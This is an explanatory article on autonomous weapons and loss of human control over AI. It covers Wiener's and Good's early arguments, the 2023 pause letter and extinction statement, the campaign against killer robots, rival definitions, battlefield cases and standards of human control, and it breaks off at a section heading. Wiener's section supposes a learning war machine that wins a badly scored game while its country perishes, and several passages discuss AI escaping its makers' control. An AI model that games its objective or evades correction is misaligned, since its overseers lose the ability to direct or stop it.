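# Autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI as risks in public debate

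## How the two risks came into public debate

Autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI) are recurring risks in public debate about AI. Roughly, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. States, lawyers and researchers dispute the exact wording of both definitions. The two fears have separate histories. Mathematicians were writing about uncontrollable machines in the 1960s, while the organised campaign against autonomous weapons dates from 2012 and grew out of earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

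### Models, agents and developers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written for every situation. Its programmers set up a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, run it on great quantities of text, images or other data, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs improve. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a model that takes in text and produces more. The people who train a model cannot simply tell from its numbers what it will do in a new situation, so they have to find out largely by testing.

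An AI agent is a model set up to take many actions in a row, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. A model that suggests a flight is answering a question, but the same model is working as an agent if it is given a web browser and a credit card and told to book the trip. Its mistakes can then take effect before anyone has looked at them.

The developer is the company or body that trains the model, and a user is anyone who then puts it to work, from a student to a defence ministry. When an army buys a model from a company, the developer and the army may give different answers about who controls it.

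### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, much of it written down in the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. Three of its duties often come up in debates about autonomous weapons.

Under the duty of distinction, attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the fighters and military objects. For example, a patrol may fire on a gunman across the street but not on the shopkeeper next to him.

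Proportionality applies when civilians are close to a lawful target. Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, writes that before they strike, attackers must weigh the harm they expect to civilians against the military advantage they expect to gain. If the harm would be excessive, the attack is unlawful. An artillery officer who wants to destroy one parked lorry must hold fire if the shells would probably kill dozens of people in the market beside it.

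Under the duty of precautions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians, even when the target is lawful. For example, a pilot sent to bomb a bridge should wait, if feasible, until a bus has crossed it. Planners and commanders must also check what the target is, choose their weapon and timing carefully, give a warning where they can, and call off the attack if the facts change.

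Proportionality is hard to calculate. Heyns points out that lawyers interpret it through notions like "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable military commander would do, and that the value of a target keeps changing as the fighting goes on, so a judgment that was sound earlier may become wrong.

### Machines beyond control, 1960 to 2023

The idea that machines might come to dominate people dates back at least to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave it a technical argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighting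 such things as pieces gained and mobility. Between games it reviewed the record of past games and shifted the weights towards those that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it, using a strategy that nobody had put in. Modern AI models are trained by a related procedure on a vastly larger scale.

Wiener drew several conclusions that still hold up. An off switch is not enough to control a fast machine, because the operator also has to know in time that something is going wrong. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. If engineers program a bottle factory for maximum productivity, Wiener wrote, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. People who start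 a machine they cannot interrupt should therefore check beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just a "colorful imitation" of it. He also doubted that a servant could be both brilliant and docile, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Wiener also gave a military example, in which learning machines might one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener asked fellow scientists to ensure that understanding of machines kept pace with their performance, and that people thought hard about where the new techniques might lead, but he did not call for a law or a ban.

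The other founding text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He opened by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to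 keep it under control".

That proviso is the quoted passage's only mention of safety, and it leaves the hard part, working out how to control the machine, to the machine itself. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong. The missed date does not refute his reasoning, but the reasoning establishes less than it seems to. It shows that a machine better than people at design could improve on itself, but not how fast, or whether each step would be harder than the last.

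Loss of control over AI was mostly a subject for specialists and science fiction for decades, but it reached a wider public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also asked policymakers for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm.

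The signatories raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They complained of a race to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. A Future of Life Institute newsletter listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari first. The laboratories continued to train larger models after the letter came out.

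The second text of that spring contained a much smaller request, and people signed it who had not signed the first. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Leaders of Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

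The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately short. Its preamble explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them see how many others shared it. The brevity also makes the statement vague. It commits nobody to any measure and does not specify how extinction would come about, so somebody who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as somebody who fears that the AI itself will escape control. The statement is therefore good evidence that the people building these systems took the worst outcomes seriously, but rather weak evidence about which outcome they had in mind. Five months after the statement, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good had once worked.

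### Weapons that choose their targets, 2012 to 2015

The weapons debate had begun a decade earlier, led by lawyers and disarmament campaigners. A small group of specialists had set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Heyns's predecessor at the UN had asked for an expert group on the subject in 2010. On 19 October 2012 seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later one of the seven, Human Rights Watch (2012), released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

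Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked for a treaty and national laws that would absolutely prohibit developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. They granted that no such weapon yet existed, but reported that many experts expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years. They wanted to act quickly because persuading countries to give up the technology would be harder once those countries had invested in it. Their central legal claim was that these weapons could not meet the duties of distinction and proportionality, because a machine lacks the human judgment that both require. They added that it would be very hard to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what the weapon did.

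The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 with the same demand. Several of its member organisations had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The blinding-laser ban mattered as a precedent because states had agreed to it pre-emptively. One of the campaign's principal speakers was Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), she said that leaving life-or-death decisions on the battlefield to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". The coalition has since grown to more than 300 organisations, and its demand has shifted a little. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes a treaty that would "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

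Heyns, a South African law professor, was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. He presented his report there on 30 May 2013, and Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes the session as the first time states discussed such weapons in an international forum. The campaigners wanted a ban, but Heyns called on every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons until there was an international framework for them. He also proposed that a panel of experts from law, robotics, military operations and ethics report within a year.

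Heyns stopped short of calling for a ban, partly because he found the legal case for one less absolute than Human Rights Watch did. He thought a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might well not. He also argued that even if the machines followed the law and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong for anything other than a human to decide who dies, including enemy soldiers.

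Twenty states spoke in the debate. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, none disputed that the subject needed urgent attention, and only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. The campaign had an interest in presenting the debate as a success, but it is a matter of record that in November 2013 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on the subject.

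AI researchers joined the debate on 28 July 2015, when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, announced an open letter at a scientific conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by the launch. Early signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) based its argument on cost and supply, and relied little on the law of war. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need rare materials, so if one major military power pushed ahead, others would follow, prices would fall, and the weapons would reach terrorists and dictators as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond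 meaningful human control". This is narrower than the campaign's demand, since the word "offensive" seems to leave room for defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

### A machine that disobeys and a machine that obeys

The same organisation published the 2015 letter on weapons and the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Some people, including Hassabis and Russell, signed both the weapons letter and the statement on extinction. The word "control" is also central to both debates. Given these overlaps, it is unsurprising that people conflate the two fears and often associate them with the Terminator.

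At the campaign's launch in 2013, Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said that killer robots are "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that can find and attack targets after launch with no further human involvement. Wiener and the signatories of the pause letter worried that a machine would stop doing what its makers want, while the campaigners worried about a machine that does exactly what its makers and commander want without a person deciding on each attack. One device can pose both risks, as Wiener's war machine with the badly scored game does. But a remedy for one risk may do nothing about the other. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not cover office software that escaped a company's control, and making AI perfectly obedient would, if anything, make autonomous weapons easier to sell.

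## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Soldiers call the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Armies divide it in different ways, but five steps are enough to compare the competing definitions of an autonomous weapon: find, identify, track, select and strike. A small drone sent to destroy artillery behind enemy lines can serve as the example.

### The steps of an attack

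The drone finds a target by using its camera or radar to separate an object from the background. Software then identifies the object by comparing it with patterns learned from thousands of training pictures, and outputs a label with a score, such as "howitzer, 0.87". The score measures only resemblance, so a good wooden decoy may score higher than a real gun under netting. Tracking means matching the object from one video frame to the next, so that the drone stays on the same howitzer while both move. Selecting means choosing this howitzer to attack rather than another object nearby. Striking means steering into the target and setting off the explosive.

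Machines can do all of this, and have done some of it for decades. By the end of the Second World War, radars could follow an aircraft automatically and torpedoes could steer themselves towards the noise of a ship. AI has mostly changed how weapons identify targets. Older weapons rely on one crude signal, such as heat, a radar frequency or the weight of a vehicle, whereas a trained vision model can attempt to tell a tank from a lorry.

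Selecting a target is the step lawyers argue about most, but it is technically the easiest. Once the software has a list of labelled objects, it needs only a single rule, such as attacking the nearest howitzer that scores above 0.8. If a pilot watches the video, marks one howitzer and lets the drone fly into it, the drone tracks and strikes the target, but a person has chosen it. A commander could also send the same drone over a ten-kilometre square with the rule switched on. The drone would look no different, but it would do everything after launch, including choosing the target.

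### Four definitions

The most quoted definition comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 version the first major update. The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 wording, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was "a human operator". Dropping "human" changes little because, as the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

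The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends at four particular tanks on a ridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to search the valley for any tank of that model is autonomous. A weapon that can pick targets and fire on its own is autonomous even if its crew can override it at any moment.

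The Pentagon uses the American definition to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, not which weapons to forbid. The review is meant to ensure, among other things, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

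This text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ordered annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego then asked what the Pentagon was doing to keep such a quick revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a parallel attempt by senators to write their own rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the Pentagon's deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 definitions are the latest that can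 safely be quoted.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, has a broader definition. UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the United Nations, quotes it as covering any weapon system "with autonomy in its 'critical functions'", meaning that it can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and attacking includes any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy them. The definition does not require the weapon to use AI or be able to kill.

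The ICRC's definition is deliberately broad. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which concerns an expert meeting of March 2016, the ICRC argued that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits on autonomy should lie. A definition confined to future machines would have excluded that experience. A broad definition need not lead to a broad ban. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) called for banning systems that target people and limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

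China's definition is the narrowest. In a position paper to the UN talks in April 2018, the Chinese government listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the name used in those talks):

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the device".
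4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities in a way "exceeding human expectations".

The newest wording comes from the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of governmental experts (GGE) kept revising a draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target, or if its users only destroy objects with it. The draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

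The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the Chair's later presentation. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. Just before the adoption, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the deciding words are "is capable of", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The group had considered but did not adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

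In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the American one. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack, it still meets the definition. By implication, a weapon that can only pursue a group of targets picked by people does not meet it.

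The agreement is a working description and is not binding. Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu drone discussed below, stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and open to later revision.

### The definitions on five cases

Five kinds of equipment show where the definitions differ. One is a close-in gun modelled on the American Phalanx, which finds incoming missiles by radar, tracks them and fires by itself once its crew has switched it to automatic. Another is a loitering munition modelled on the Israeli Harpy, a small explosive aircraft that circles over an area for hours and dives on a radar that starts transmitting.

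| Case | US directive (2023) | ICRC | China (2018) | CCW expert group (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside: the directive does not apply to mines | Yes, in a crude form | No: it does not learn | Probably not: a pressure fuse identifies nothing |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, on automatic | Yes, but usually exempt from senior review | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | Yes |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Yes, if it searches for a type of radar | Yes | No: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Yes, if it picks among radars of a type |
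| Drone that finishes its attack alone after jamming | No, if a person had picked the target | Probably not, if a person had picked the target | No | No, unless it can also pick targets itself |
| Decision-support system | No | No | No | No |

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether they include landmines. Every mine attacks without a person choosing the victim, which is why the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Pentagon explicitly excludes them. Under the CCW wording, the answer depends largely on the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how governments argued over that word in 2025. The wording joins its three verbs with "and", so a weapon that lacks one of the functions is not covered. A fuse that reacts to ten kilograms of pressure does not identify anything in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue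 that it does so crudely, by sorting heavy things from light ones, but other treaties already cover mines, and few governments would want to reopen that subject.

The same radar-homing weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. In the American scheme, a homing missile is semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at one known radar, using tactics that make it likely that nothing else will be in view when its seeker switches on. A Harpy sent to wait for any enemy radar that switches on is autonomous. The classification depends as much on how far and how long the weapon can search as on its electronics.

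The jammed drone is the hardest case. If the pilot has marked one lorry and the link then fails, the drone is only carrying out the pilot's choice, and the Department of Defense expressly classes this sort of terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. If the lorry drives into a barn and the software switches to another lorry, the machine has selected a new target. Both behaviours can run on the same computer. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but that armies field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Under the American text, such a weapon is exempt from senior review if the armed forces intend to use it only in its semi-autonomous mode. The CCW text classifies weapons by capability, so it seems to cover the same weapon whatever its crew intends.

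The CCW approach is harder to evade in principle, since a government cannot remove a weapon from the definition by writing a manual. But it is not obvious how an inspector would apply the definition, because a software update can quickly add or remove the capability, and the inspector cannot tell from a drone's casing which version is running.

Decision-support systems, which propose targets that a person then approves or rejects, fall outside all four definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* objects to this and argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, because software that passes targets from sensor to commander to gun may affect an attack more than anything inside the shell. The argument has merit, but such a wide definition would cover much ordinary headquarters software, and rules written for drones would suit that software poorly.

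### Why China's wording excludes almost everything

To count as an autonomous weapon under China's definition, a weapon must have all the listed characteristics, and most of them are defects that no army would want, such as being impossible to stop or attacking regardless of the target. A present-day attack drone with AI guidance lacks several of these characteristics. It may have a radio link through which an operator can call off the attack, its software looks for particular kinds of vehicle, and its developer normally fixes the trained model before take-off, so it does not learn in flight. The landmine comes closest of anything in today's arsenals. It kills, needs no operator, usually has no off switch and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but it does not meet the definition because it does not learn.

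China's five characteristics contrast sharply with the draft text from the CCW's GGE on LAWS. Under that draft, states would have to avoid inherently indiscriminate LAWS, and should make sure that people can deactivate a system in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission through real-time learning. These rules make sense only if some LAWS can meet them. If every LAWS had China's five characteristics, all of them would break the rules by definition, and there would be no permissible LAWS to regulate.

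China's list makes more sense as a description of what to ban than of what exists. In a 2022 paper, the government attributed the same characteristics to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and treated others as acceptable. But a state could support a ban on those terms without giving up any weapons. Some other governments have reserved the term for weapons capable of human-level cognition, which would have a similar effect (Congressional Research Service, 2021). China, a member of the CCW, did not block the 2026 wording, which omits indiscriminate effect, evolution and the impossibility of termination.

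### What is documented in war

The best-established cases are the least famous because they involve defensive systems that have been in service for decades. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea about a mile from the ship, according to US officials who spoke to CNN. The gun's use is well confirmed. The officials did not describe its settings, but the gun is designed to fire automatically at missiles that are seconds away.

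An older and deadlier example comes from the invasion of Iraq in April 2003, when a Patriot air defence battery displayed a false track that looked like an incoming missile. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how the crew brought the launchers to ready while the system was set to fire automatically. It fired and hit a US Navy fighter jet, killing the pilot. By the American or ICRC definition, a weapon operating autonomously had killed a person years before deep learning became widely known. The evidence is strong because the American military investigated the loss of its own aircraft.

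Loitering munitions that can home on radar have been used in combat, but it is seldom known whether they were homing by themselves. In May 2025 Pakistan's armed forces said they had shot down about 25 Harop munitions launched by India. An operator can steer the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, by video or let it home on radar emissions by itself. Wreckage can prove that a Harop was used, but not which mode it was in.

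#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most cited example of an autonomous weapon is also the weakest. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones the previous year to attack the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons. It called them lethal autonomous weapons systems, programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and said they had a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

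News organisations reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or identify an attack in which the drone had chosen the target without a person. The panel described what the drone could do and then, in general terms, what happened to the convoys. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous features, but after the report came out, its chief executive told *Nikkei* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The presence of Kargu-2 drones in Libya is well supported, while an autonomous attack there is possible but unproven.

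Companies that sell drones to armies benefit from calling them "autonomous", and from denying it once diplomats and journalists begin to ask. So neither STM's brochure nor its denial is good evidence of what happened on a battlefield.

#### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine is the largest testing ground for machine guidance. Pilots there fly small attack drones by watching a video feed. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, and so do hills or buildings when the drone drops low. Developers therefore added a small computer that lets the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle.

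Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Her figures indicate only the rough scale of the improvement, because they come largely from people involved in the programme and conditions at the front vary a lot. Such drones are undoubtedly in wide use, but they count as semi-autonomous under the American scheme when a pilot marks the target, as with the jammed drone in the table.

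Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, was similar. Ukraine's security service said that its pilots controlled the drones remotely, and that some drones switched to AI after losing their signal, followed a planned route and detonated on reaching a designated target. Videos and satellite pictures confirm the attack and the destruction of bombers, but the claim about the software comes only from Ukraine. Even if it is accurate, people chose the targets and the drones carried out that choice.

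Claims that weapons have selected their own targets are fewer and less well supported. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked on its own on a small scale. No outside observer has confirmed those attacks. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. This is better evidence than a company's claim about its own product, because the agency had recovered drones and described their parts, including a computer module powerful enough for image recognition, but it is still one side's interpretation of enemy hardware. The module shows that onboard target selection is feasible and perhaps intended, but does not establish that any particular V2U attacked something no Russian operator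 had chosen.

#### Software that recommends targets

In an August paper for the CCW talks, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites reports on Ukraine's AI drones, Israel's Lavender system and American use of AI in operations against Iran. The last two cases involve software that helps people find targets, so none of the four definitions covers them.

Lavender became public in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scored how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had been trained on data about known members. Early in the war it flagged up to 37,000 people. A sample check had found that about 10% of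 its identifications were wrong, but officers approved its output anyway. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Other software then alerted the military when a flagged man entered his home, and bombers struck him there, often with his family. The officers said commanders allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

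The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software sorted information about people and that humans authorised the attacks, but they disagree over how much the humans checked. The consistent accounts of six insiders, which *The Guardian* also published, are substantial evidence. But the insiders are anonymous, and no outsider has examined the system or its logs, so the 37,000 figure and the one-in-ten error rate are unaudited testimony. A separate Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack, and the military has acknowledged using it to produce targets faster.

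In 2026 the United States used the same kind of software in a war between states, its campaign against Iran. News organisations reported in March that US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to propose and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed that his staff used AI tools to sift large amounts of data and said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. An official quoted by NOTUS also said that a human is always in the loop. The military has therefore confirmed that it used AI, but outsiders have only its word for the quality of the human review. Neither official said how long a person spent on each target or how often anyone rejected one.

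## What human control over a weapon means

Governments readily agree that people must stay in control of weapons, because they mean different things by "control". Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Yet at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control an important part of complying with the law of war and said states should choose the forms of control for themselves, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments disagree about what a person must know, decide and be able to stop to be in control of a weapon.

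### The rival standards

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and demanded such control over every individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation. They started from two cases they expected most people to reject: a weapon that uses force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding what is happening at the target. They argued that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings, time for the user to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

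Campaigners and the ICRC support "meaningful human control" as the standard. The ICRC used the phrase again in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to states in November. In March 2026, over 70 states supported either this phrase or the similar UN wording as a binding standard, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of Pentagon Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones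 over a base may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city.

The American standard is vague, but its review procedure is specific. Under the 2023 text, three officials must approve a weapon that is not exempt before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary in charge of acquisition must approve it. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Engineers must have tested it under realistic conditions, and lawyers must have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review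 in cases of urgent military need.

The wording on human control in UN talks has kept changing. In November 2024, the expert group's draft included a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase did not specify whether a person had to act during the attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether indirect control, such as control exercised before the system selects its target, could be enough. In UNODA's *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), several delegations noted "growing convergence" on the revised phrase "human judgement and control". But the draft had replaced the ban with a duty to maintain control, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*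 (2026) objected that it did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control.

By the last session, in September 2026, the draft specified what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the main components: a responsible chain of command, limits such as those on targets, area, time and number of attacks, a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. That week the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement".

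The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". According to the automatic transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one.

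The report that the group adopted on 4 September included the new order. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were missing. In November the treaty's Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

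### What each standard would allow

No court or conference has applied these standards to particular weapons, so the entries below are interpretations. The drone is the one from the previous section that hunts howitzers.

| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Control and human judgement (UN report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun fires automatically at missiles while the crew watches | Yes | Yes, usually without senior review | Yes |
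| Drone searches ten square kilometres for an hour | Only if the commander knows what else is there | Yes, after senior review | Yes, within limits on target, area and time |
| Drones search a whole province for a month | No | Possibly, if the reviewers find it appropriate | Hard to justify, but no fixed limit rules it out |
| New drone goes to the front without senior approval, with a pilot who understands it well | Probably, if it is reliable | No, unless the Pentagon waives the review | Probably, if the state has tested and reviewed it |
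| Officer approves each name on a computer's list in 20 seconds | No | The directive does not cover it | The report does not cover it |

The American standard puts the fewest limits on how a weapon behaves in the field but has the strictest paperwork requirements. Approval from officials in Washington cannot give the person using the weapon the understanding that Article 36 calls for.

The bottom row shows a gap in the other two approaches. The UN's requirement of control does not cover decision-support systems, because they fall outside the UN definition. A government could avoid the requirement by adding an approval button, even if the officer pressing it has no time to check anything. The law of war would still apply, including the duty to verify targets.

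### Tracking and tracing

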